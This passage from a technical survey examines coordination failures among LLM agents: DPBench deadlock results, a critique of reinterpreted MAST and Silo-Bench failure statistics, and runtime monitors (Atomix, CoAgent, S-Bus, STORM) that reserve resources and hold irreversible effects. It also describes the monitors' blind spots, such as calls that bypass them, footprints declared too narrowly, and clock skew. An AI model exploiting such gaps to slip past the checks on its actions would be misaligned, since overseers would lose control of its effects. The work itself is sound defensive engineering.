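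Agents in the same team can talk to each other, which the incumbents in *ClashBench* could not. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether conversation helps, using the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about deadlock. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At every step, all five simultaneously choose to take the left fork, take the right fork, release what they hold or wait. If two agents reach for the same fork, a fixed rule gives it to one of them.

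If every agent takes its left fork first, all the forks are in use and no agent can eat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count this as a deadlock, even though an agent could still release its fork at the next step. They also count a run as a deadlock if some agents haven't eaten enough after 30 steps. The table shows the results when the agents could not communicate.

| Agents | Runs | Deadlock | 95% interval |
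|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48–86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74–97% |

No model deadlocked less often than random choice, although GPT-5.2's rate was statistically indistinguishable from random. This is probably because all five agents in a run use the same model and see the same kind of situation, so they tend to choose the same fork, whereas random choices differ. The standard prompt named the puzzle, described deadlock and asked the agents to avoid it, but this general warning was not enough to prevent deadlock.

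Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

| Condition | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 30 | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% |
| Memory of the last three steps, no messages | 20 | 85.0% |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' choices | 20 | 5.0% |
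| Prompt with a fixed order for taking forks | 20 | 0% |

One round of messages made no significant difference, with 26 deadlocks in 30 runs instead of 27. Llama 4 Maverick deadlocked more often with one round, 28 times instead of 23, though this could also be chance. With a single round, agents can announce their plans but can't change them after hearing the others'. Three rounds let them settle on different roles. The agents then did what they had announced 76.2% of the time, which was enough to prevent deadlock in all 20 runs. With only 20 runs, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. The extra discussion required four to five times as many model calls.

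The fixed order worked equally well without any discussion. Even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents took the left, so the five could never all hold the fork on the same side. This is easy to arrange when one developer writes the prompts for a whole team, but harder when the agents belong to different users, as in the retail example, because nobody has given them a common rule.

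Hasan and BusiReddyGari's results only partly support their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides whether agents deadlock. The protocol clearly mattered for Gemini, but they tested three rounds and the ordering rule only on that model, and under the same protocol the five models' deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%. Deadlocks among Gemini agents fell to 10% with ten agents at the table. This doesn't mean that larger teams are safer, because a deadlock in this game requires every fork on the table to be in use, while in a real system two agents can deadlock no matter how many others are running.

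The agents got stuck even though the game lets only one agent hold each fork at a time. A monitor that grants reservations on each resource separately could lead to the same deadlock, so it also needs a rule for the order in which agents reserve resources, or a way to break deadlocks.

### Are coordination failures really conflicts?

Yang and colleagues argue in a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that many communication and coordination failures are "fundamentally" concurrency problems. In one of their examples, agent A sends out a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. They treat each agent's mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it, so they see this apparent communication failure as C acting on a stale read.

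To show that the problem is common, the position paper reinterprets figures from two studies. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) audits runs of seven popular multi-agent frameworks and builds a taxonomy of failures called MAST. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark and shares three authors with the position paper.

| Recorded failure | Source | Rate quoted | Cause proposed by Yang and colleagues |
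|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent misalignment | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |
| Premature submission | *Silo-Bench* | 37.2% | Nothing made agents wait for one another |
| Consensus failure | *Silo-Bench* | 29.9% | Agents held conflicting states |

The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* presents MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure developed from 150 recorded runs, with close agreement between human annotators. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 runs. One of the taxonomy's three broad categories is *inter-agent misalignment*, which *ToMAS* (2026), a benchmark based on MAST, defines as agents failing to track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. This definition doesn't require a shared resource, so it includes cases where an agent misreads another agent's role even though nothing has changed since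 it last looked.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a total of 32.3% for misalignment, including drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) and withholding information (0.8%). The remaining type, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as an inconsistency between an agent's reasoning and its behaviour, accounts for the other 13.2%, and an agent can make that mistake by itself. Ignoring input and withholding information are the types closest to a stale read, and together they account for 2.7%.

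*Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents these percentages as results from its own runs, but they may be the original MAST figures, because their total matches the 32.3% that a blog post, *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, reports for MAST. Both totals are lower than the 36.9% in the position paper.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) gives the reinterpretation some support by reporting that the systems behind MAST shared a workspace, so stale reads were at least possible. But agents that share a workspace may still take turns, and Khan found no stale generation in the MAST recordings that the software could parse.

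**Silo-Bench**, by Liu and colleagues, splits the data for a problem among up to 100 agents. Each agent sees only its own portion, and all must reach the same correct answer by exchanging messages or files. The strongest of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time on average. In one failure, an agent submitted 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. In another, 100 agents submitted 12 different answers to the same question.

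Yang and colleagues add the two *Silo-Bench* rates and report that 67.1% of failures involve concurrency. The sum is wrong, because both rates are shares of about 301 labelled runs, including 153 successes, and 67 runs have both labels. Counting each run once gives

112 + 90 − 67 = 135

runs, or 45% of the total. If all 135 failed, they make up 91% of the 148 failures, so the correct share could be higher than the quoted one.

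The larger difficulty is that the labels don't describe conflicts over a resource. Each agent's portion of the data stays fixed. The agents also work in rounds, and messages and files from one round become visible only at the start of the next, so nothing an agent has read changes while it is thinking. An agent that submits too early lacks some of the information it needs, but what it has is still current. A monitor could help by holding submissions until every agent has reported, but it would be checking that the information is complete, not whether footprints overlap. A run can have more than one label, but in 28.6% of labelled runs agents received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer.

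Most runs also failed when agents did not share files. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 31.5% of runs with a shared file system, 38.9% with direct messages and 40.4% with broadcasts. Counting mailboxes as shared state, as Yang and colleagues could in reply, would make almost any communication failure a concurrency failure, including many that a conflict monitor could not detect.

They also cite a complete loss of performance at "high contention". Liu and colleagues varied the number of agents, and the total amount of data grew with it. On the hardest tasks, the success rate of a single GPT-OSS-120B agent with all the data fell from 80% on the smallest problems to 10% on the largest, while the team's fell from 41% to zero. Coordination added to the losses, but the problems also got harder.

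The position paper restricts its claim to systems where agents read or change shared state, and says that systems with disjoint inputs face less risk. *Silo-Bench* gives its agents disjoint inputs, so a fairer test would vary how agents share a workspace. In one such comparison that Yang and colleagues cite, coding agents scored 63.3% with separate working copies and checks before merging and 55.5% in a shared workspace, while a single agent scored 57.2%. This suggests that interference can cancel the benefit of adding agents, although the checks may account for some of the difference.

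### How often agents need the same resource

How often agents cause damage in everyday use depends on how often they need the same resource at the same time and on what they do when that happens. *ClashBench* and *DPBench* measure only what agents do, because their designs guarantee that agents will need the same resource. They therefore do not estimate how many of an organisation's tool calls would conflict. Their results do give good reason not to rely on an agent's own judgement, a general instruction or a single exchange of messages once a conflict exists.

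MAST and *Silo-Bench* don't supply the missing number either, because their labels record how a run failed, not which resources the agents were using. Yang and colleagues point out that current evaluations can't separate failures of capability from failures of concurrency, so a system with a 70% success rate might be losing another 20% to stale reads without anyone knowing. They propose benchmarks that vary the level of contention and count the conflicts.

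Such benchmarks would show how damage grows with contention, but an organisation would still need to know how much contention occurs among its own agents. For that, it needs timestamped logs of every read and change the agents make during ordinary work, including the runs where nothing went wrong, which incident reports leave out.

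## Prototype designs: how a monitor knows what each call will change

A monitor needs the footprint of every call, but a tool call doesn't include one. According to Lyu and colleagues, software can't derive it from the call alone either, since one command to a cluster may trigger others. Four prototypes from 2026 address this in different ways. In Atomix, developers describe each tool's footprint in advance. In CoAgent, a language model can write the description when an agent needs a new tool. S-Bus uses agents' web requests to reconstruct what they have read, and STORM tracks the versions of the files agents open.

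### The check-and-reserve procedure

A monitor built from the parts these designs share would follow eight steps, using a version number for each resource and a table of reservations. The version number rises by one with every change to the resource. Each row of the table records an agent, a resource, the version the agent started from, whether the agent is reading or changing the resource, and when the reservation expires.

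1. Intercept the call before the tool runs.
2. Reduce the resource names in the call to one canonical form, so that two spellings of the same name match.
3. Derive the footprint.
4. In a single atomic step, which no other call can interrupt, compare the footprint with current reservations and versions, and record a new reservation if nothing stands in the way.
5. Let the call run, or else block, hold or flag it.
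6. Execute the call.
7. Record what the call actually changed and raise the version numbers.
8. Release the reservation when the effect has settled or the time runs out.

```
handle(agent, call):
    names = canonical(call.arguments)
    reads, writes = footprint(call.tool, names)
    atomically:
        busy  = anything in reads or writes that a peer is changing
        stale = anything the agent has read that has changed since
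        if busy or (writes and stale):
            return respond(busy, stale)
        reserve(agent, reads, writes, expiry)
    result = execute(call)
    atomically:
        raise the version of everything the call changed
        update the agent's own rows
    return result

release(agent, resource):     # on settlement or expiry
    delete the row
```

This version lets an agent change something that another agent is only reading, which avoids the deadlock that two-phase locking would cause in the canary example.

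The monitor records the version before a read runs, as Atomix does. If another agent changes the value between those two steps, the reading agent gets the new value but the table shows the old version, which at worst causes a false block later. If the monitor recorded the version after the read, it could pair an old value with a new version number and then miss a stale read.

### Two agents and one order

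In the retail example, agent A cancels an order while agent B prepares to change its address. Suppose A's tool writes the order number as "#W2041" and B's writes it as "w2041". The monitor converts both to `retail:order:W2041`. Reservations last 60 seconds from the agent's latest call.

| Time | Event | Decision | Order version | Reservations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A looks up the order | Run | 1 | A reading version 1, until 60 s |
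| 2 s | B looks up the order | Run | 1 | A reading version 1, until 60 s; B reading version 1, until 62 s |
| 30 s | A cancels the order | Run: A's version is current and no peer is changing the order | 1 | A changing version 1, until 90 s; B reading version 1, until 62 s |
| 31 s | The cancellation settles | Release A's row | 2 | B reading version 1, until 62 s |
| 41 s | B sends the new address | Stop: B read version 1 | 2 | B reading version 1, until 62 s |
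| 43 s | B looks up the order again | Run | 2 | B reading version 2, until 103 s |

At 43 seconds, B finds the order cancelled and can tell the customer.

### Why the check and the reservation must be one step

If the monitor checked first and recorded the reservation a moment later, it could make the same mistake as the agents and rely on a table that another call was about to change. Suppose the cancellation and the address change arrive three milliseconds apart. If both checks run before either reservation is recorded, both find the order at version 1 with no peer changing it. The monitor then records both reservations and runs both calls.

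*S-Bus* holds one lock from when it starts comparing versions until it has stored the new content. This works because S-Bus holds the shared text itself and can store it almost instantly. A monitor in front of a booking service can't lock its whole table while the tool runs, which may take minutes, so it locks the table only for the check. The reservation then protects the resource until the call ends.

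Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, reaches the same requirement from runtime verification, the study of how to check running programs against written rules. Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the monitor.
- The monitor handles decisions and effects one at a time, so that it always checks against what has really happened.
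- It rejects every unsafe call.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually stops the tool.

With concurrent calls, an ordered log isn't enough to meet the second condition. The log can list two calls in the right order even though the monitor approved both before either had run.

Ordinary databases already provide the atomic step, so developers don't need to invent it. *S-Bus* compared its own server with the databases PostgreSQL and Redis while agents competed for the same resources. Across 472,750 attempts to save a change, the three systems reported 427,308 conflicts and accepted no stale writes.

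### When an agent crashes

If agent A's program crashes at 30.5 seconds, its row still shows that A is changing the order. Without an expiry time, that row would block other agents from changing the order indefinitely. With one, the row expires at 90 seconds, but the cancellation may or may not have gone through, so the monitor has to check the order itself before it lets another agent change it.

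Mohammadi and colleagues tested this uncertainty by stopping Atomix at four points around a database write, 50 times at each. The change was lost every time Atomix stopped at either point before the write, but never when it stopped afterwards. No change took effect twice, because Atomix gives each change a key that identifies repeats. These were unit tests of a single process with a local database, so they don't cover crashes across several machines.

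Some tool calls run for more than a minute, so a fixed 60-second reservation would expire before they finished. Another agent could then start its own change, and the slow call could overwrite it. To prevent the overwrite, the monitor can renew the reservation while the tool runs, or the tool can reject a write based on an outdated version.

Atomix has the same tradeoff between releasing too early and too late. For each resource, it keeps a *frontier*, a marker that the software running the agents moves forward once all earlier work on the resource has finished. In one test, that software never moved the frontier, and all 200 trials got stuck. When it moved the frontier too early, all 200 trials made changes in the wrong order and broke the workload's rules. An agent that hangs can block all others waiting for the same resource until a timeout removes it.

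### Atomix: a description for every tool

Atomix wraps each tool in an *adapter*, a short piece of code that a developer writes once. The adapter extracts the footprint from the call's arguments, then describes and classifies the effect. Where possible, it also supplies a way to undo the effect. The prototype's 20 adapters average about 17 lines each for these descriptions.

The effect class determines when a change becomes final, and therefore how long the action stays in flight.

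| Effect class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If Atomix abandons the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A database write or a refundable booking | The tool runs immediately | Atomix runs the undo action |
| Bufferable | A local file write | Atomix stores the change and reports it as staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | An email or a money transfer | Atomix holds the call and reports it as queued | The tool never runs |

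People and programs outside Atomix can see a reversible effect before it is final, so someone could act on a hotel booking that Atomix cancels a minute later. Holding every booking back would prevent this, but an ordinary booking service can't support that.

Sometimes a call's arguments don't identify the resource. For example, a tool that cancels a customer's most recent order might take only the customer's name. The adapter then registers all of that customer's orders as a conservative "may touch" footprint, and narrows it once the result shows which order the tool cancelled. Before making anything final, Atomix *seals* the footprint of the whole piece of work. If a tool later reports a read or change outside the sealed footprint, Atomix abandons the work.

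All of this depends on the adapters being right. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into them and counted the damage over 200 trials per error.

| Error in the adapter | Broken workload rules | Leaked irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Footprint too broad | 0 | 0 |
| Footprint too narrow | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| No undo action | 0 | 35 |

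An overly broad footprint causes no damage, but it makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily, a delay this test didn't measure. If the footprint is too narrow, the monitor doesn't detect the overlap and lets the call run without an alert. Atomix does at least raise an alert when an undo action is missing.

A wrong effect class can do more damage than the 17 leaks suggest. In another test, Atomix should have held back 500 emails because the work behind them failed or became outdated. It sent none of them when the effect class was right, but 300 when it was wrong, including every email that depended on a stale read. Atomix still detected the stale reads, but only after sending the emails.

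These experiments show the consequences of each error, but not how often developers make it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave an automatic adapter checker for future work.

### One resource with several names

Even correct footprints can fail to reveal a conflict if two adapters use different names for the same thing. A file can have a relative and an absolute path, and a button on a web page can match several selectors. Atomix converts each name to a type and a path. Two names overlap if they have the same type and one path contains the other, comparing whole segments. The folder `/repo/src` therefore overlaps `/repo/src/app.py` but not `/repo/src2`.

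Mohammadi and colleagues built 28 test cases in which two calls should conflict, involving files, shop records, web pages and reads that later writes depend on. Comparing their canonical names caught all 28 conflicts. Comparing the names as raw text missed 12, as did using precise names without the rule for overlapping paths. Treating everything as one resource caught all 28 too, but also raised 28 false conflicts. Since the team wrote both the rules and the cases, the perfect score shows that the rules work as designed but doesn't show that they cover every alias in a real company's systems.

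### CoAgent: building tools for agents that use a shell

CoAgent arranges resources in a tree. Some nodes are things that already have names in the system, such as files and directories. Others are groupings that agents reason about, such as a whole cluster. A tool that lists deployments can declare the group as its footprint, which would cover the new deployment in the canary example.

A developer or a model registers each tool with a declaration of its footprint. To call the tool, the agent fills in named slots, and CoAgent assembles the cluster request from them, so the agent can't add an undeclared resource through the arguments. Background changes that the request triggers remain a problem, because the declaration has to cover them too.

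A shell is much harder to handle because it lets an agent type almost any command, and one line can delete a folder, restart a server and download a file. The simplest safe approach is to assume that every command could affect anything, but agents would then have to run their commands one at a time.

Lyu and colleagues instead remove the working agents' shell access and have a separate agent, the *ToolSmith*, build tools for them. The ToolSmith may read anything in the target system but may not change it. When a working agent needs a new tool, it sends the ToolSmith a description or the exact command it wants to run. The ToolSmith identifies what the command reads and changes, adds any missing resources to the tree, writes an undo action and returns a tool with a fixed footprint.

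In a test on 71 incident-repair tasks from AIOpsLab, the ToolSmith started with no tools and ended with 25, of which 13 read from the cluster and 12 changed it. Half of the 25 existed after the first 13 tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used the same model and an ordinary shell.

The experiment measured task success rather than contention, so the result doesn't show that the monitor detected conflicts. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to guidance from the tool list. For example, an agent that sees a tool for listing service ports may think to compare the ports. The ToolSmith also kept its session open through all 71 tasks, so later agents benefited from what it had built for earlier faults.

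The experiment addresses a serious doubt about declared footprints by showing that agents can manage without unrestricted shell access. All 12 tools that changed the cluster had a working undo action. But Lyu and colleagues don't report how often the ToolSmith declared footprints correctly, and Atomix's tests show how much damage a footprint that is too narrow can cause.

### S-Bus: reconstructing reads from web traffic

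S-Bus doesn't require agents to declare what they read. Agents fetch shared documents from its server through ordinary web requests, and the server logs which version each agent received. When an agent saves a document, the server checks whether any other document in that agent's log has changed. If one has, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to fetch the new version and redo its work.

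In an example from *S-Bus*, four agents work on a bug in Django, a web framework. Each writes its own document, and all read a shared description of the database. After two agents have read version 3 of the description, a third changes it from PostgreSQL to SQLite, creating version 4. The server then rejects documents based on version 3. A check on the saved document alone would have accepted them, because no other agent had changed them.

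S-Bus also ran agents that planned data pipelines, with each agent writing one part and reading all four. When the server counted stale reads but did not reject saves that relied on them, 590 of 639 saves relied on one. When it rejected such saves, none of the 638 successful saves did, as the check guarantees. The 590 is therefore more informative, and it reflects a design in which every agent read every part while the others were writing. With the check on, the server rejected about 14 to 16 save attempts in each trial, nearly one for every save it accepted.

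Lyu and colleagues correctly cite a figure of 74% for reads that are invisible to the server. In a coding workload with GPT-4o-mini, 95,022 of 128,622 references to documents (73.9%) had no matching web request. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across the ten task areas. However, the monitor would not necessarily miss 74% of the reads that matter.

The *S-Bus* experiment counted document names in the model's output, but an agent can mention a document without relying on it, or rely on one without naming it. The paper also defines a hidden reference in two ways. One passage counts a reference as hidden if the agent hadn't fetched the document during the session, and another if it hadn't fetched it in the same step. Under the same-step definition, a document fetched at step 5 and used again at step 12 counts as hidden, although the log still contains its version and the server would notice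 a change.

When the log covered the whole session, it contained 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. Those reports are unreliable. In a separate check, a language model rejected 32% of the claimed uses and a human annotator rejected 49%. If the same error rates apply here, the log still contained at least 99.6% of the genuine uses that agents reported, because false claims don't remove real reads from the log. The error rates therefore don't support the estimate in *S-Bus* that the log covered less than 70% of genuine reads. Nobody measured how many uses the agents failed to report.

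The earlier estimate that a monitor would spot both reads in a cycle only about 7% of the time is therefore far too low for a server that keeps a log of the whole session. The log still can't include information that arrives by another route, such as a document a user pastes into the conversation.

### STORM: checking every file the agent has read

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply a similar check to program code. Their system, STORM, gives every file a version number, and agents read and edit files through a single editing tool. A write by agent *i* passes only if, for every file *g* that the agent has read,

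observed version of *g* = current version of *g*

Otherwise STORM rejects the write. It returns the current content of the target file, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. It also briefly reserves the target for the rejected agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

Finding the footprint takes no extra work, because the editing tool already receives the name of every file. But STORM counts an agent's next edit as depending on every file the agent has read, so an agent that has searched through fifty files can lose an edit because another agent corrected a comment in one of them.

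On 16 Python projects with missing code, a STORM team using Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. Agents that worked in separate copies and merged them later passed 63.8%, a team that relied only on instructions to stay out of each other's files passed 65.4%, and a single agent passed 66.4%. With the other two models, STORM still beat separate copies but did worse than a single agent, scoring 70.5% against 75.3% with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 63.2% against 65.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

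The version check may not explain all of the gain with Claude. STORM's agents also explained the purpose of each edit in code comments, and they could see one another's progress as it happened. The comments help with conflicts that version numbers can miss. If two agents write the same helper function in different files, with incompatible arguments, neither has necessarily read anything that changed, so a version check may not detect the conflict.

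### How large a resource should be

A monitor has to decide how much counts as one resource. Larger units produce more false blocks and smaller ones more misses.

| Unit | Harmless pair that the monitor would stop | Harmful pair that it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Restarts of two unrelated services | A change to the cluster and one to an outside database it uses |
| File | Edits to two unrelated functions | Incompatible edits to two files, if neither agent has read the other's file |
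| Function | Two compatible edits to one function | A change to a function's arguments while a peer adds a call to it elsewhere |
| Database row | A note and a new address on one order | Two refunds on separate orders that together exceed a customer's limit |
| Field | Two updates that set the same value | A cancellation and an address change on one order |

A complete footprint could prevent several of these misses. If the peer's footprint includes the function it calls, the monitor will detect a change to that function's arguments. Detection therefore depends more on an accurate footprint when the units are smaller.

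In STORM, a manager agent normally gives each agent different files, but it can divide the functions of one large file between several agents. Because STORM checks versions by file, an edit to one function then invalidates another agent's pending edit to a different function.

Dividing the work carefully reduces such overlaps but doesn't eliminate them. With four agents, 91.4% of tasks involved a single file, yet 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another agent's files. That share was 35.1% with eight agents. Liu and colleagues estimated these shares from the task descriptions and the manager's reviews rather than from recorded reads and writes.

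Atomix and CoAgent use hierarchical names, so one call can reserve a folder while another reserves a single file. The monitor can then use small units where adapters are precise and larger ones where they aren't.

No unit size prevents contradictions when agents disagree about the content itself. In one *S-Bus* experiment, several agents wrote to the same document, and a language model judged the result. It found contradictions in every document when the server checked versions and in 85.6% when later saves overwrote earlier ones. As intended, the version check made agents retry until all their contributions were in the document, including those that contradicted each other.

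### Changes that never reach the monitor

When a call bypasses the monitor, the monitor does not update its version numbers, even if the call changes a resource. Mohammadi and colleagues exclude such calls from their guarantees, and Ferrando likewise excludes any client outside the monitor's wrappers. The design therefore includes limiting the agents' passwords and permissions so that they can use only the monitored route.

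The shared service can provide a second safeguard through conditional requests, which web servers have long supported. A program specifies which version it expects, and the server rejects the write if the version has changed. This catches a change from any source, including a colleague's manual edit. *S-Bus* points out that the condition covers only the item the agent is writing, not the others it has read.

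The monitor should check for background effects both before and after a call, because a database may run its own follow-up code and a cluster may replace several programs when one setting changes. In step 7, the monitor should read the affected resources again instead of assuming that the declared footprint was complete. If it finds an extra change, it can raise that resource's version and warn agents that relied on the resource, but it can no longer prevent the change.

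Ferrando makes a related distinction between attempts and effects. When a monitor rejects a call, it should log the attempt, but the call has had no effect. A monitor that treated the attempt as an effect would raise the order's version after blocking agent B's address change, and then stop other agents because of a change that was never made.

Ferrando also proves that no method can always decide correctly when two histories look identical to the monitor but require different decisions. If an adapter omits the one read that separates a safe history from an unsafe one, a better classifier or LLM judge can't recover the difference from the same records.

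### Several monitors and uncertain order

A large organisation may run its agents in several *runtimes* (the programs that host agents and carry out their calls), each with its own monitor. The monitors then have to agree on the order of events, even though their clocks won't match exactly and messages between them can arrive late.

Suppose agent A changes an order at 30.0 seconds and agent B reads it at 30.1, but the clock in A's runtime is 0.2 seconds fast. The change is stamped 30.2 and the read 30.1, so the read appears to come first. A monitor that sorted events by timestamp would treat B's information as stale and block B's next change. If B's clock were fast instead, a read just before the change could appear to come after it, and the monitor would miss a stale read.

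Ferrando's prototype, AgenticRV, assumes a single central event layer, and its formal model doesn't cover reconstructing the order of events across separate systems. It collects events from LangGraph, from tools that use the Model Context Protocol and from agents that communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol, and orders them by arrival rather than by timestamp. When a local agent delegates work to a remote one, AgenticRV receives messages and status updates but not the remote agent's internal tool calls. Shared task numbers can link these records, but they don't establish which change came first.

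Version numbers solve part of this without synchronised clocks. If B's read returned version 2, it came after the change that created version 2, even if their timestamps are in the opposite order. The precedence graph needs only the order of conflicting calls, and two conflicting calls always share a resource, so reliable version numbers for each resource are enough to build the graph after the calls have run.

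To prevent conflicts, a single monitor must handle all reservations for a given resource. Otherwise, two monitors could each approve a change to the same order before receiving the other's update. An organisation could, for instance, assign orders to monitors by order number. A call that needs resources from two monitors would then have to obtain both reservations or neither, and requesting them in a fixed sequence would avoid deadlock.

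Keeping backup copies of a monitor can also let conflicts go undetected. S-Bus can run on three servers, one of which leads while the others copy its records. Copying takes about 5 milliseconds. If the leader fails during that time, its replacement may lack an agent's latest reads and accept a stale save. No stale saves were accepted in 30 trials with a forced failure, but with so few trials, the true rate of blocking them could be as low as 89%. *S-Bus* says agents should repeat their reads after a change of leader. The system's log can also be wrong under HTTP/2, a version of the web protocol that can reorder requests on a shared connection, unless agents declare their reads themselves.

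Atomix runs in a single process. Mohammadi and colleagues outline but haven't built a distributed version, which would need a shared store for the frontiers, agreement between servers before any frontier moves, and copies of the effect log.

Monitors that depend on one another also need a rule for lost connections. When a required decision is missing, AgenticRV can either let the call through or block it. If it detects a gap in the events sent to a monitor, it marks that monitor as out of sync so that the operator doesn't mistake decisions based on incomplete records for reliable ones.

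## Experiments on responses: blocking, waiting, retrying and notifying

When a monitor finds an overlap, it can refuse the call, make it wait, make the agent start over, hold the call only if its effect couldn't be undone, or run the call and tell the affected agent afterwards. The choice determines how much harm a false block does and how long a bad result can go uncorrected.

| Response | When it acts | What the agent experiences | Main cost |
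|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | Before the call runs | An error, ideally with the current state | At least one more model step |
| Make the call wait | Before the call runs | A slow tool | Idle time and possible deadlock |
| Abort and restart the agent | Before the call runs, or afterwards by undoing earlier changes | The loss of its work so far | Repeated reasoning and tool calls |
| Hold irreversible effects | Before the call runs | A receipt for a queued effect | No result to work with yet |
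| Run the call and notify | After the call runs | A message, if it relied on the old value | A wrong state for a while, and a repair that depends on the agent's judgement |

In the retail example, refusing the address change at 41 seconds would protect the order. With notification alone, the address change could run before agent B saw the cancellation notice, and B would have to correct the order afterwards.

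### Atomix's commit rule

Atomix separates running a tool from making its effect final. It treats a stretch of an agent's work, typically reading, planning and writing, as one transaction. Each read and effect gets a number from a rising counter, which Mohammadi and colleagues call an *epoch*. If e(T) is the highest epoch in transaction T, and R(T) is the set of resources in its sealed footprint, T can commit only when

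frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in R(T)

The software running the agents may raise a resource's frontier to e only after every transaction that touches the resource and has an epoch lower than e has committed or aborted. If the rule also covered transactions with an epoch equal to e, T would wait for itself.

The frontier sequences transactions but doesn't check whether the data they read is still current. Suppose agent A's cancellation has the lower epoch, and agent B read the order before A cancelled it. Once A commits, the frontier can rise and B's transaction can proceed, even though B read the order as pending. Atomix therefore compares the version of each resource B read with the current version. If any has changed, it aborts B's transaction and schedules a retry from the new state.

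If nothing is stale, Atomix runs any extra check that a developer has supplied. It then commits, which releases the effects it was holding and makes the rest final. If it aborts instead, it undoes the completed changes in reverse order. The extra check can enforce business rules, which version numbers don't capture. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 invalid changes without such a check and none with it.

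Atomix therefore combines three of the responses in the table, since it makes transactions wait their turn, aborts those with stale reads and holds irreversible effects.

### The contention test

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this rule on the race over retail orders. Every agent read an order, paused to plan and then wrote to it. In the contested version, all the agents worked on the same order, and in the uncontested version, each had its own. The pause was either simulated or filled by a call to GPT-4o-mini. A violation means two conflicting changes to the order both went through.

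The test compared Atomix with three simpler controls. A *per-call lock* protects the order during each tool call. A *workflow lock* lasts from an agent's read to its write. *Optimistic validation* takes no lock and rejects a write if the order has changed since the agent read it.

| Control | Violations per run, 4 agents, simulated pause | Average wait in that test | Violations per run with GPT-4o-mini, 4 agents | Same, 8 agents | Average wait on separate orders, 8 agents |
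|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 0 ms | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 ms |
| Per-call lock | 4.91 | 0 ms | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 ms |
| Workflow lock | 0 | 112 ms | 0 | 0 | 105 ms |
| Optimistic validation | 0 | 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 ms |

Per-call locks made almost no difference because agents release them between reading and writing. The GPT-4o-mini results fit this explanation. With four agents, one write is safe and the other three are based on stale reads, and with eight agents, seven writes are stale.

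The workflow lock prevented every violation by making the agents queue. If four agents arrive together and each holds the lock for a time *h*, they wait 0, *h*, 2*h* and 3*h*, or 1.5*h* on average. An average wait of 112 milliseconds therefore implies that each agent held the lock for about 75 milliseconds. If each agent held it for a minute, the average wait would be a minute and a half. The lock in this test also covered all the orders, so agents queued even when they were working on different ones. With 64 agents on separate orders, a single global lock made them wait 2.4 seconds on average, which a separate lock for each order would have avoided.

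Optimistic validation matched Atomix in every column of the table, but it rejected 3 writes per run with four GPT-4o-mini agents and 7 with eight. (The main text of the Atomix paper gives 3,000 rejections per 100 runs, ten times the four-agent rate.) Mohammadi and colleagues count these rejections as a disadvantage and attribute none to Atomix. But Atomix also aborts and retries after a stale read, and they don't report how often this happened. If all four agents read the order before any of them writes, three will have stale reads under either method. The test therefore doesn't show that Atomix repeats less work than optimistic validation.

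In tests with parts of Atomix removed, violations returned to 4.83 per run when it stopped registering reads and to 4.87 when it stopped aborting on stale reads, which shows that the stale-read check had prevented them. Replacing the separate frontiers with one global frontier caused no violations, but it raised the average wait to 113 milliseconds because unrelated work had to queue.

A harder test added random tool failures and a confirmation email, with four agents working on two orders. At a 10% failure rate, 84% of Atomix's runs were free of errors, compared with 82% for optimistic validation, 81% for the workflow lock and 67% with no control. The first three results are statistically indistinguishable. Atomix's agents still had to wait when GPT-4o-mini did the planning, for 635 milliseconds per run compared with 1,651 under the workflow lock.

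### Effects that nobody can undo

The monitor has to act before an email or payment call runs. Mohammadi and colleagues built a workflow that ended with a real email or web notification, then made the steps leading up to it fail in five ways: a tool failed, another plan was chosen, data that had been read became stale, a developer's check rejected the work, or time ran out. They ran 100 trials of each, for a total of 500 in which no message should have been sent.

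| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No control | 500 |
| Compensation: undo the completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and run again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

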